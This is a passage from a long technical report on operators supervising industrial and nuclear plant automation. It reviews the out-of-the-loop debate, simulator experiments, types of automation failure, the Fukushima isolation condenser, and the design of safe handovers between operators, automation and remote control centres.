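
The operators' own ratings suggested the opposite. The more the system did, the more trouble they reported with being out of the loop, and the worse they rated their cooperation with the automation. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the degree of automation accounted for about 20% of the variation in the out-of-the-loop ratings, 41% in the cooperation ratings and 30% in awareness, after allowing for differences between people.

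### The reply from the hypothesis's authors

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

The first objection is that the hypothesis concerns the loss of the automation, but in this experiment a valve stuck while the procedure system worked properly. A good aid might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve, and a more capable one might help more. Jamieson and Skraaning consider this definition of failure too narrow because the fault stopped the automation from doing its job. Both sides have a point. The experiment shows how crews with different amounts of help cope with a plant fault, which matters to any plant owner, but not how they would cope if the procedure system skipped a step or recommended the wrong one.

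The awareness measure is a more serious problem. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. General knowledge of the plant would also produce good scores. And because operators answered only after the scenario ended, a crew that had been confused for twenty minutes might have worked everything out by then.

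The rise in awareness is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the questionnaire didn't measure what operators knew when the valve stuck. There were still good reasons to use it. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the same questionnaire detected differences between scenarios in another Halden experiment, and in their view no awareness measure is fully validated for process control. Stopping a simulation to question the crew also disturbs the work.

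Wickens and colleagues also complain that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the predicted trade-off. An earlier experiment on procedure automation, which Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed, did measure it. On an EDF simulator, participants did routine work more efficiently with automated procedures, but automation had no effect on their awareness, workload or handling of failures. The efficiency gain fits the hypothesis, but the lack of effect on failure handling does not. However, most participants were engineers, not licensed operators, although a later table in the source slides lists them as licensed. They also worked alone and could choose not to use the automated procedures.

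The fourth objection is that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. If the difference between two conditions has a standard deviation of 60 seconds across crews, the average delay must be at least about 70 seconds for eight crews to give an 80% chance of detecting it. A 30-second delay would usually go undetected. Jamieson and Skraaning later added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments and calculated a power of 94%. They still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This makes a large effect unlikely under these conditions, but power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, and the analysis could still have missed a smaller one.

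Wickens and colleagues' last objection is that the study played down the operators' ratings, which fit the hypothesis. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the operators may have disliked the system or found it unfamiliar, and that experiments would be unnecessary if opinions were enough. But the operators were professionals judging their own work, and the effect was strong. They may have sensed a loss of control that would have mattered in a harder scenario, or that they made up for by working harder. The ratings are a good reason to run a better test, but they do not show that anyone took over badly.

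Another problem is that the crews met the same kind of fault in every condition. Only the first stuck valve could have surprised them, and surprise is a large part of a real takeover. The task did not become trivial, because Jamieson and Skraaning found that some crews never discovered the block-valve solution and others used it late. Still, a crew that expects something to go wrong watches more closely than one on an ordinary night shift.

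Wickens and colleagues call the question open for complex workplaces. They add that accident and incident reports in aviation often list the same problems, such as loss of awareness, as possible causes. Those reports show that experts can fall out of the loop, but not how often experts with the same automation recovered without an accident, or whether less automation would have helped.

### A cold start-up in Halden

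A 2009 Halden experiment tested much heavier automation, which took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did basic monitoring while everything was normal. The operators, who had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant, stepped in when systems failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning went back through the data expecting to find operators who had fallen out of the loop. They looked for poor awareness scores and poor task performance, and used a record of button presses that a process expert made during the sessions whenever a crew seemed to lose or regain its grasp of events. After initial filtering, 17 cases looked like probable out-of-the-loop events and 127 did not. Experts then examined the 17 in detail using video, simulator logs and interviews, and the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent.

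If none of the 144 cases was genuine and the cases were independent, the true rate is probably below about 2%. That is encouraging for human supervision, particularly as the automation was new to the operators. But the method could detect only cases that stood out from the rest. If heavy automation had made every crew slightly slower, no case would have stood out, and the study had no comparison with less automation to reveal the slowdown.

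Another reanalysis by Jamieson and Skraaning casts doubt on whether anyone can measure the degree of automation in a working plant. In a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six simulator scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by counting how many controllers, protections and automatic sequences were active, how long they ran and how often operators replaced them with manual control. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

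This makes the hypothesis hard to apply to a whole plant. A designer who adds an automatic sequence in one place and an approval step in another may be unable to tell whether the plant has become more automated. The difficulty doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a researcher can still compare two versions of the same procedure system.

### Expert rail signallers

The best study comparing how expert staff handle routine and disrupted work comes from the railways. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a large London signal box, each with at least five years' experience there. The signallers used a training simulator of the area they controlled every day, with three levels of automation that were all in regular use on British railways. At the lowest level, signallers set every route by hand. At the middle level, trains followed fixed routes until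 the signaller changed them. At the highest level, software chose the routes from the timetable and settled conflicts between trains.

Halfway through each 30-minute session, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to send trains around it.

| Automation | Workload before closure (1–9) | Workload after closure (1–9) | Performance over the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
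| Low | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Medium | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| High | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Signallers with the most automation had the least work even after the platform closed, but their workload rose most steeply. They had only been watching, and suddenly had to work out routes themselves. They also spent more time placing electronic reminders on the track layout. Staff normally use these to keep trains off a section of line, but these signallers also used them to stop the software from sending trains the wrong way.

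The performance column is weak evidence against the hypothesis because the simulator gave only one score for each session, so a good first half could have hidden a poor second half. The software also kept routing trains in the rest of the area, and the signallers knew its limits well. Balfe and colleagues therefore show only that experts can take back part of a job from familiar automation after 15 quiet minutes, whereas a control-room operator may have to take back the whole job after months without practice.

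### What counts as a failure

The argument over the stuck valve grew into a wider one about which failures are a fair test of such predictions. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers have never agreed on this. A narrow definition of failure covers only faults in the automation itself. A very broad one also covers every misunderstanding by the operator, so almost any bad outcome would count.

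They propose three categories of automation failure, which Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, sets out with examples. Applied to the stirred tank, they look like this:

| Category | What goes wrong | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | The automation stops or produces faulty output | The program that sets the feed rate loses power |
| Systemic failure | The automation runs as designed, but bad data, another system or unexpected conditions defeat it | A sensor reads 10 °C too low, so the program keeps heating |
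| Interaction breakdown | The design prevents people from understanding or directing the automation | The program enters start-up mode, and the main screen doesn't show it |

Skraaning and Jamieson take their leading examples from aviation. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a flight-control program worked as designed but acted on unreliable sensor data. Researchers would learn little about such an event from an experiment in which the automation simply switches off.

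After an elementary failure, the program has stopped and the operator taking over has to run the tank by hand. After a systemic failure, the operator first has to notice that a program that appears to be working is doing the wrong thing. Operators who have only been watching may miss signs that those controlling the tank themselves might notice, such as the tank seeming to need more heat than usual. If the lumberjack hypothesis is right, its effects could well be larger after systemic failures, but none of the plant experiments described above tested it this way. The Halden valve was a mild example of a systemic failure because the procedure system stopped, which gave the crew a clue.

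Other researchers agreed that a broader definition was needed but disagreed about what to do with it. van Paassen (2024) suggested a different set of categories and argued that, to an operator, any fault that takes away the automation's help is a failure of the automation. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), which also draws on aviation, argues for focusing less on types of failure and more on whether the display shows what the automation is doing. But a display cannot reveal a sensor error that the system has not detected, so researchers still need to know which failures people can catch unaided.

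Some defenders of the lumberjack hypothesis also accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic automation failure. That weakens the first of the five objections, but it doesn't address the dispute over the awareness measure or the small number of crews.

### New simulators and a decisive experiment

Halden has built a smaller laboratory to study systemic failures. Operators work there one at a time on a simulator of a small modular reactor with built-in automation. Skraaning describes scenarios in which automation hides a fault in the process, keeps running without detecting it, or works against another automatic system. The researchers want to learn how such failures affect operators and then test ways to help them. His October 2024 presentation gives the aims and set-up but no results.

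*A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) introduces a testbed at Idaho National Laboratory for comparing levels of automation. The paper is about the need for such a facility, so it is not evidence for either side of the dispute. The experiment in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* does not settle the dispute either, because it was about workload and trust, not recovery from a failure.

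Regulators need an answer fairly soon, because analysts will have to estimate how often operators of small modular reactors will make errors before there is much operating experience. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) is a first step towards those estimates. It draws on published work and interviews with experts, and predicts that the level of automation will greatly affect what operators do.

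A decisive experiment would use licensed operators and compare two versions of the same system. In one, software would analyse the situation and the operator would choose the action. In the other, software would choose and act while the operator watched. The meta-analysis found its largest effect between these two levels of automation, but on very little evidence. All the operators would first work several uneventful hours, which would provide the missing measure of routine performance.

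Each operator or crew would then face one failure without warning. The automation would stop for some and continue using a false reading for others. Just before the failure, the researchers would briefly pause the simulation and ask about the plant's current state, such as whether a certain valve was open and whether the temperature was rising. The main result would be the time from the failure to the right corrective action, compared with the time available before the protection system tripped.

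The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Only the first failure is a surprise, so each crew can contribute only one result, and the two versions need separate groups. Suppose response times have a standard deviation of 90 seconds and a one-minute delay would matter. An 80% chance of detecting that delay would require about 36 crews in each group. With three people per crew, that is 216 licensed operators for one type of failure, and twice as many to test both types equally well. Testing operators individually, as the new Halden laboratory does, would reduce the 216 to 72 but leave out the help that crew members give each other.

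Several simulator centres could share the work by running the same scenarios. In its own series of experiments, the NRC dealt with one difficulty in comparing results across groups by having a former licensed operator on the research team play the senior operator, so that every participant had a similar experience.

The case for keeping people in control would be much stronger if operators took at least a minute longer to recover when the software had been choosing the actions. If the experiment ruled out a delay that long for both types of failure, supporters of human supervision could reasonably call a few hours out of the loop a manageable risk. If a delay appeared only with the false reading, designers would have more reason to improve fault detection and less reason to hand routine decisions back to people.

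None of this would measure the skill that operators lose over months or years, because even a long simulator session lasts only a day. Plants that already use AI controllers could study that loss directly. At Yokkaichi, operators could spend an afternoon controlling the column by hand in the simulator used to train the AI, and the company could compare the results with plant records from before 2022.

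## How a transfer of control should be carried out

A crew that knows the plant well can still take over badly. The automation may stop controlling a valve before an operator has taken it over, an operator may accept control without knowing that a pump has stopped, or two people may each believe that the other is in charge. These failures are a problem for all four views, because even in a plant that can keep itself safe, control passes between automation and operators during start-up and maintenance.

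A complete takeover has nine steps. Something triggers it, and a display announces it. The operator gets a briefing on the plant and the automation, shows that they are ready, and accepts control. The control system then aligns its signals, switches control, and confirms the switch. If nobody accepts in time, the automation moves the plant to a safe state that the plant can hold without further skilled action.

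### Which steps have guidance behind them

NRC reviewers check designs against NUREG-0700, whose guidelines cover most of these steps separately. The numbers in the table come from the 2020 edition. The combined sequence is inferred from those guidelines and from ordinary control engineering.

| Step | Closest guideline | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Warn operators when conditions leave the automation's reliable range (9.3-8) | Warning established; choice of threshold is inference |
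| Announcement | Notify operators before an automatic change, with time to adjust (9.4-5) or override it (9.6-3) | Established |
| Briefing | Explain how the change affects the automation, the plant and the operator's duties (9.4-3) | Content established; a single briefing is inference |
| Readiness check | No direct guideline | Inference |
| Acceptance | Require operators to verify a change with significant consequences (9.4-4) | Verification established; making the switch wait for it is inference |
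| Signal alignment | A matter for control engineers | Established engineering practice |
| Switch | Let operators stop most automation and assume control (9.3-1); show who holds a shared control (7.1-2) | Established |
| Confirmation | Confirm that the change has happened (9.6-5) | Established |
| Fallback | Provide procedures for going to manual when automation fails (9.8-1) | Procedures established; an automatic move to a safe state is inference |

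"Established" here means that reviewers apply the guideline, not that trials with plant crews have proved it. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) explain in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* that they reviewed research on how automation affects people, drew general principles from it and turned these into the automation guidelines. They also warned that many of the studies had students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop screens, a weakness also common in the research on taking over control.

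### Trigger and announcement

The trigger has to start the transfer while the operator still has time to act effectively. For a conventional program, the range of conditions in which it works reliably is often easy to define. The NRC's example is a process that works as long as its input measurements stay within set limits. In the stirred tank, the rule might be that the two temperature sensors agree to within 2 °C. The range is harder to define for an AI controller, because every reading can be normal while the combination is absent from the training data. Engineers can measure how far the current readings lie from the training data, but they have to judge what distance should trigger a transfer. As with adaptive automation, the NRC has no guideline for choosing the threshold.

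A handover triggered only by the controlled temperature will often come late. If a cooling pipe is clogging, the automation keeps the temperature on target by opening the valve further, so the handover comes only once the valve is fully open and can't provide more cooling. Designers can avoid this by also triggering a handover when the automation nears its limit, for instance when the cooling valve passes 85% open. If the trigger is set too early, however, the crew will keep getting requests to take over a process that is running well.

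The NRC wants operators to be notified before an automatic change and again as it happens. If the change will affect the operator's tasks, the first notice must come early enough for the operator to adjust. The display should also match the urgency of the change, so a change that needs no immediate attention gets an unobtrusive message. However, even a prominent message is ineffective if it arrives among hundreds of others.

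According to the US Chemical Safety Board's 2024 report, liquid naphtha, a flammable petroleum product, overflowed from a tower at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022. The overflow happened during a long process upset, and the naphtha reached a drum that normally held fuel gas. Two employees were draining the drum when the released naphtha formed a vapour cloud and caught fire, killing both. The control room had received more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire, or about one every 12 seconds. The board concluded that the alarms overloaded and distracted the operators and contributed to delays and errors in responding to critical alarms.

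A common benchmark in the process industries defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Toledo averaged about 51 alarms every ten minutes, though more than one operator shared them. The accident was a spreading upset, not a botched takeover from a single controller, but operators that night would have had to pick out a takeover request from all the other alarms.

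A takeover request should therefore have its own sound and its own place on the screen, separate from the alarm list, and it should stay there until somebody answers it. This goes further than the guidelines, which call for notice but do not require the automation to wait for a reply. During an alarm flood, the designer may do better to have the automation keep the task or shut the equipment down than to give the operator another job.

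### The briefing

An operator taking over the stirred tank at night needs a short account of its condition, such as "temperature 158 °C and rising half a degree a minute; cooling valve 85% open; one temperature sensor failed at 02:10; next feed increase due in six minutes." The last item is easy to leave out, but if the operator doesn't know that an increase is due, nobody will decide whether to cancel it.

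Different parts of the NRC's guidelines call for most of this information. When a mode changes, the display should show what the automation will now do, how the plant will respond and what the operator is responsible for. Where automation works through a sequence, operators should be able to see which tasks it has finished and which remain. They should also be able to ask for the reasons for an action, and to get a short answer before a long one.

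The briefing also has to cover what the automation has been compensating for. O'Hara and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps the level steady in a leaking tank by pumping in more water. The operator who takes over has to work out quickly whether the program or the tank is at fault, and can't do so from the level alone. If the briefing also includes the fact that the inflow has doubled in an hour while the level stayed the same, the operator has reason to suspect the tank.

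The most dangerous error in a briefing is to present an old reading as a current one. An operator may know a valve's last commanded position, its last indicated position, or its actual position now. These agree in normal operation, so people easily forget the difference.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, the crew of Unit 1 at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant lost track of whether the valves on the unit's two isolation condensers were open. These condensers cool a shut-down reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor condenses in tubes inside a tank of water and runs back by gravity, as long as the valves on the loop are open.

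According to the December 2011 interim report of the Japanese government's investigation committee, the earthquake struck at 14:46 and the condensers started automatically six minutes later. At about 15:03 the operators stopped them because the reactor was cooling faster than the permitted 55 °C an hour. They then controlled the pressure by opening and closing a valve on one of the two loops. That valve was closed when the tsunami knocked out the power at about 15:37.

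As the power supply failed, the indicator lights went dark and the isolation logic sent signals to close other valves on the loops, because its designers had set it to treat a loss of its own power as a sign of a broken pipe. The crew therefore knew what they had last done to one valve, but not what the automation had done to the others as it lost power.

At about 18:18 some of the lights came back on and showed that two valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam outside the building, but the steam soon stopped. Fearing that the condenser had run out of water, they closed one valve again at about 18:25 and left it closed for around three hours. Staff in the site's emergency centre didn't learn of this and went on believing that the condenser was cooling the reactor. None of the operators had run an isolation condenser in service before.

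In terms of this sequence, control passed to the crew with no announcement, briefing or confirmation. A better display might have helped if it had its own battery, showed the automation's last commands, and gave the time of each valve's last valid reading so that nobody mistook an old reading for a current one. The benefit would still have been limited, because some of the valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them, and needed power that the plant no longer had.

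Since the accident, the NRC has added a section on degraded displays and instruments to NUREG-0700. According to Higgins and colleagues, its topics include marking invalid data, showing where information comes from and supporting a move to backup systems. *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues, 2025) develops further review guidance.

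### Readiness and acceptance

A readiness check guards against operators accepting control by reflex. Pressing a button shows only that somebody is at the desk. In a more demanding check, the operator might have to say how the temperature is changing and which sensor has failed. If each question has four possible answers, an operator who guesses both will pass about 6% of the time.

No experiment described so far has tested such a check in a control room. It also takes time, it may annoy a crew that is already coping, and operators could learn to copy the answers from the screen without thinking. It suits slow, planned transfers best. For an urgent transfer, the designer has to choose between a quick takeover by a person who may not be ready and an automatic action that needs no person.

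Responsibility moves at the moment of acceptance. What acceptance involves depends on how the operator and the automation were already sharing the task. O'Hara and colleagues define five levels of automation for nuclear plants: manual, shared, by consent, by exception and autonomous. NUREG-0700 has separate guidelines for each of the middle three.

| Arrangement | Who does what | What the display should show | If the operator doesn't respond |
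|---|---|---|---|
| Shared operation | Automation does some parts of the task and operators do others | Finished parts, input needed, and when one side must wait for the other | Any part that depends on the operator waits |
| Operation by consent | Automation acts when operators direct or approve it | Tasks done and still to do, conditions for approval, and the options at each stopping point | Automation stays at the stopping point |
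| Operation by exception | Automation does everything until it meets a specified situation | Why it paused, what the operator needs to judge the situation, and the options | Automation stays paused |

The phrase in the last row has two meanings. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the exception is the operator's objection, so the action goes ahead if the operator says nothing. In the NRC's scheme, the exception is a situation that the automation meets and needs help with, so the action is held up until the operator responds. If a supplier and a plant use the phrase differently, an operator could think the automation is carrying on when it is waiting for the operator.

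In a takeover, the automation should keep control until somebody explicitly accepts it, provided that the automation is still working well enough to do so. A lack of response should never count as acceptance, because control could then pass to an unattended workstation. NUREG-0700 comes close to this by requiring operators to verify any mode change with potentially significant consequences, but a design could meet that requirement by having them verify the change afterwards.

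A plant can also move between these arrangements without going to full manual control. O'Hara and colleagues describe a computerised procedure that normally runs a series of steps and then stops for approval. Operators may want to control each step themselves temporarily, which changes operation by consent into shared operation. This small transfer leaves the operator well informed and could serve as an intermediate stage in a larger one.

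The transfer from fully automatic operation to manual control is the largest, and it has the least specific guidance. The NRC's 2020 edition gives no guidelines specific to the fully automatic level, so reviewers have to rely on the general guidelines about notice, modes and control.

### How much time a takeover needs

All these steps take time, and a designer can check in advance whether the plant allows enough of it. Suppose that a storage tank is 60% full and its level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute. The program that controls the outlet has lost a flow reading and asks the operator to take over. At 90% the protection system will stop the whole line. The time available is

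(90 − 60) / 2 = 15 minutes.

The operator needs some of that time for each part of the job. These figures are illustrative:

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Detect the request | 2 |
| Understand the situation | 4 |
| Decide what to do | 1 |
| Act | 1 |
| See the level respond | 3 |
| Total | 11 |

The operator can complete the takeover with four minutes to spare. If the level rises by 4 points a minute instead, only 7.5 minutes are available, 3.5 fewer than the operator needs. The designer then has to make the action automatic, for example by having the program close the inlet. This kind of takeover takes too long whenever the level rises faster than about 2.7 points a minute (30 points divided by the 11 minutes needed).

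The same calculation gives the deadline for the request. The level rises 2 points a minute, or 22 points during an 11-minute takeover, so the program must send the request before the tank is 68% full. A warning at 75% would come too late, even though it would seem cautious.

Four spare minutes are also a less safe margin than they seem, because operators vary in how long they take. If the median for the whole takeover is 11 minutes and NuHF-Claw's formula applies, the chance of taking longer than 15 minutes is about 13%. The chance of taking longer than 30 minutes is about 1 in 6,000, but that figure comes from the far end of a curve meant for routine work at a screen, so it shouldn't be relied on for a rare and confusing event. Even so, having 30 minutes available is clearly much safer than having 15.

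Nuclear designers often follow a 30-minute convention, as German designers have long done. Automatic and passive features must be sufficient on their own for the first half-hour after an event, and the safety analysis does not rely on operator action during that time. The convention allows for the confusion just after a trip and avoids arguments about whether a particular crew could have responded in eight minutes or twelve.

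Half an hour is a round number, though, not a measured limit, and a task isn't necessarily feasible just because it falls after that point. If somebody must open a valve by minute 35 and needs 11 minutes to do it, the first clear sign of trouble has to appear by minute 24. If the automation hides the fault until minute 28, the valve won't be open until minute 39, even though the plant has met the convention. Operators can also act earlier under the convention. The Fukushima crew took control of the condensers about 17 minutes after the earthquake, and the tsunami arrived after the half-hour had passed.

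The US approach puts more weight on the individual task. Higgins and colleagues quote guidance from NUREG-0711, the NRC's companion document on the design process. Under this guidance, a very short response time is a reason to automate a function, but a function should preferably go to people if they need to stay involved to take it over later. Designers can't always satisfy both. For the fast-filling tank, they would have to automate the inlet and find another way to keep the operator informed.

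Estimates like the 11-minute one need testing with real crews. When a plant validates its control room in a simulator, NUREG-0711 requires the tasks to include taking over manual control from automatic systems. A test that started with the operator already at the right screen would leave out the two minutes for detection and probably much of the four minutes for understanding.

### Aligning the signals and making the switch

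The manual and automatic control signals also have to match at the moment of transfer, or the switch itself will disturb the plant. Engineers call a switch without a jump in the signal a bumpless transfer. It matters most when a loop goes from manual back to automatic.

A common type of controller calculates the valve position as

output = gain × error + stored term.

The error is the difference between the target and the measurement. The stored term, which engineers call the integral, builds up while an error persists and removes the small offset that the rest of the formula would leave.

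Suppose an operator has been holding the stirred tank's steam valve at 62% by hand. The tank is 3 °C below its target, and the gain is 2 percentage points of valve opening per degree. For the controller to start at the same 62%, its stored term must be

62 − (2 × 3) = 56.

If the controller still holds a value of 40 from before the operator took over, it will calculate 40 + 6 = 46%. The valve will close by 16 points at the moment of the switch, cutting the steam to a tank that is already too cold. The operator may conclude that the automation is faulty and take over again.

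The usual remedy is tracking. While the operator has manual control, the controller keeps recalculating its stored term from the actual valve position and the current error, so it can take over at any time without a jump. Another method sets the target to the current temperature when automatic control resumes. The error is then zero, the stored term is 62, and the controller can bring the target back gradually. But the operator has to know that the target has moved, or the tank may stay 3 °C too cool all night.

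When control passes from automation to the operator, manual control has to start from the last automatic output. This is simple with an on-screen control, which can display the valve's current position as its starting value. A physical knob may be set to a different position, and the operator then has to match it to the valve's position before switching.

An AI controller may have no stored term to adjust. Many calculate a new position from the latest readings, so a controller that calculates 75% would move the valve by 13 points as soon as it took control. Designers can first run the controller in the background and show the operator the difference, and they can limit how fast the valve moves. At 1 point a minute, the change would take 13 minutes, and the operator could watch the tank respond and stop the process if something looked wrong. The limit would also slow an urgent correction,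 so the controller might need a faster limit for movements towards safety.

A smooth switch can also mislead the operator. If the automation hands over a cooling valve that is already 98% open, the valve's position doesn't jump, but the operator can add almost no more cooling. The display should therefore show the valve's remaining travel as well as its position.

After a transfer, exactly one person or program should have control. For controls that several people can reach, the NRC's guidelines call for a clear indication of who can operate the control, and another before anyone overrides that person. It is reasonable to apply the same rule between a person and a program. Otherwise, an operator could close a valve and the program, still controlling to its own target, could reopen it. Operators should also be able to stop most automation and take control on their own initiative, though who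 should prevail in a disagreement is a separate question. The NRC makes an exception for functions that people couldn't perform reliably, such as a reactor trip.

### Confirmation and the safe state

The screen should show "manual" only once the controller is actually in manual mode. If it shows "manual" as soon as the operator presses the button, and the controller rejects the command, the operator will wrongly believe they are controlling the tank's temperature manually. NUREG-0700 requires clear feedback that an input has been received and that the resulting action is complete, along with a highly visible display of the current mode.

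Other people need the confirmation too. A field operator about to open a drain should know whether a person or a program will respond to the falling level. At Fukushima, the crew closed the valve, but this never became widely known, and people elsewhere made decisions as if the condenser were running.

The operator may not accept control, perhaps because they are dealing with a fire or have stepped away. In the storage tank that is filling at 2 percentage points a minute, the operator accepts control after detecting the request and understanding the situation, then needs five more minutes to decide, act and see the effect. Minute 10 is therefore the latest useful moment to accept. If the automation closes the inlet itself at that point, it needs about four minutes to act and detect the level responding. By then the tank will have reached about 88%, just below the trip. With a less predictable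 process, the designer would want the automation to stop waiting sooner.

O'Hara and colleagues say that automation should degrade safely when it becomes unreliable and alert people in time for them to get more involved. They don't specify what "safely" means for a given plant. Stopping the stirred tank's feed would be unsafe if the program also left the cooling fully open, because that would create the cold tank of unreacted liquid described earlier. A better fallback would stop the feed and hold the temperature until the remaining liquid had reacted.

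Fukushima's isolation logic shows how much the choice of a safe position can depend on the accident the designers had in mind. Closing the condenser's valves limits the release if a pipe has broken, but it removes the reactor's last means of cooling if the pipe is intact and all other cooling has been lost. Designers should check a fallback against each credible reason for a takeover, especially loss of power, which may also be what prevents operators from responding.

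If the fallback for an unanswered request is to shut down the plant and lose a day's production, operators will be tempted to press "accept" before reading the briefing. A less disruptive intermediate step removes some of that pressure. For example, the automation could halve the feed when the request goes unanswered and shut it off only if conditions get worse.

None of this works if the automation has failed completely, because it can't wait for an answer or carry out its own fallback. The protection system and the plant's passive features have to cover that case.

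### Handing control back

Handing control back to the automation follows the same steps with the roles reversed, though it seems easier because the operator usually starts it at a calm moment and the automation does not tire. The operator requests it, and the automation checks whether it can take over, for example whether its sensors agree and the temperature is within the range where it works reliably. If it can't, it should reject the request and give the reason.

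When an operator hands control back to automation, the briefing is the weak point, because the operator may have made changes that the automation can't detect, such as closing a hand valve. A program that resumes its old sequence may then try to send liquid through the closed valve. The operator needs a way to enter such changes, or a checklist for undoing them before the handback. NUREG-0700 already provides for automation to request information that it can't get from its instruments, while keeping such requests to a minimum.

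Targets can also be out of date. Suppose the automation had a target of 160 °C when the operator took over and cooled the tank to 140 °C because of a leak. If the automation regains control with that target, it will start heating at once. Bumpless transfer won't prevent this, since the valve can start from the right position and still move in the wrong direction. Before the switch, the display should show the automation's target, its step in the sequence and the first action it will take, and the operator should approve all three.

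Setting up automation needs particular care because, as the NRC notes, setup errors have caused many automation failures. Under the guidelines, the system should automatically check the values and settings that operators enter. For example, a program might prompt the operator to confirm any target more than 10 °C from the current temperature.

After the switch to automatic, the operator should watch until the automation has made at least one correction and the tank has responded, because the plant may behave unexpectedly, as it did for the Nordic turbine operators described earlier. This is ordinary good practice, but how long to watch is a matter of judgement. Ten minutes would cover several corrections in a loop that takes three minutes to respond, while a slow distillation column might need an hour.

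### Transfers between sites

Remote operation adds a transfer from one group of people to another, in a different building and possibly a different state. *Characterizing the Human Factors of Offsite Monitoring and Remote Operation* (Hughes Green, Morrow and colleagues) defines remote operation as command and control of a reactor from outside the site boundary. Receiving data off site is only monitoring. US plants already send data off site through the Emergency Response Data System, which Idaho National Laboratory describes as sending plant data directly to the NRC's operations centre without giving the centre any control.

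In practice, it is less clear who holds authority. If an engineer at a monitoring centre recommends cycling a valve, the local operator still decides. If a supervisor at the centre directs the operator to raise the power, authority has arguably moved off site, even though the operator still works the controls.

Hughes Green and colleagues describe two arrangements for remote operation. In one, the site keeps a full control room with staff who can take over. In the other, the site has only a limited panel for shutting the reactor down, and people may travel there only when needed.

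Where there is a full local control room, the two crews need reliable communication and a way to establish and verify who has control. They also need matching displays. If red means "open" in one room and "stopped" in the other, the receiving crew can misunderstand the state of the plant even when every reading is correct. Even small differences in terms, or in how operators move between screens, can cause trouble. The crews could reduce the risk by reading key values aloud to each other and comparing them before the switch.

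Evidence on such transfers comes mostly from other industries. At sea, remote crews have tended to handle quiet stretches in open water, while skilled people on board took over near the shore, where traffic is heavy and teamwork matters more. Hughes Green and colleagues identify handoffs between remote and local control as particularly difficult. The shipping pattern suggests transferring control before the hard part begins, but a reactor crew may not get the warning that a ship's crew gets from seeing the coast ahead.

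Handing control from a remote centre to the site carries a special danger, because the link can fail during the exchange. Suppose the centre sends "you have control", the site replies "we have control", and the reply never arrives. The remote crew can't tell whether the site has taken over. An extra acknowledgement doesn't solve the problem, because it could be lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

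A designer can prevent two crews from controlling the reactor at once by having the reactor's own equipment keep the record of who has control. Each transfer would give the new holder a numbered permission, and the equipment would accept only commands that carry the current number. If the site took over with permission 8, the equipment would reject a delayed command that the remote centre had sent under permission 7. The remote crew might still be unsure who was in charge. This design is an inference from how engineers build other distributed systems, not an NRC requirement.

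Other designs protect the messages themselves. *Digital twin verification for advanced reactor remote operations* proposes a computer model that would check both the plant data going to the remote centre and the commands coming back. Slides in Sandia National Laboratories' *Remote Operations* (2026) describe the planned arrangement for MARVEL, a microreactor at Idaho National Laboratory, as "allowlisted control", which lets through only commands on an approved list. An approved command can still be wrong at a given moment, so the list limits the damage but doesn't replace the operator's judgement. MARVEL is not due to run at full power until 2028, so it offers no operating experience yet.

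When the link fails completely, the automation can continue for a while if it is working properly, and should then move to a safe state without waiting for instructions. If the nearest qualified person is 90 minutes away by road, the plant has to hold that state for 90 minutes, plus the time the person needs to get inside, understand the situation and act.

Hughes Green and colleagues report that NRC staff were still considering whether a safety analysis may rely on remote operators, because losing the communication link could be a safety concern wherever an accident requires operator action. A backup network helps only if the same storm or cyberattack can't disable both networks. The self-reliant plants in the new US rules largely avoid the problem because their safety analyses rely on no human action, on site or remote.

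The NRC has since moved closer to review guidance with RIL 2026-01, *Remote Operations for Advanced Reactors*, which its list of research letters dates to 13 April 2026. Its subtitle refers to a technical basis and "recommendations for guidance", which goes further than the companion letter on autonomous operation. Morrow and Hughes Green explain that it covers centralised control centres and hybrid arrangements that split duties between on-site and off-site staff. Besides clear authority, they want communications that hold up during abnormal events, cyber disruptions and periods of poor connection. At a minimum, control should have one holder at any moment, both sites should be able to check who it is, and the plant should stay safe while they check.

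## What keeps operators engaged without over-relying on the machine

A carefully designed transfer of control can still fail if the operator stopped following the process hours earlier, or accepts a wrong recommendation because the last fifty were right. Operators who are too suspicious of the automation and recheck everything it does get little help from it. Designers have proposed displays, working habits and training to keep operators between these extremes. Licensed nuclear crews have tried some of the displays, but the evidence for most of the other ideas comes from students and volunteers.

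### Showing what the automation is doing

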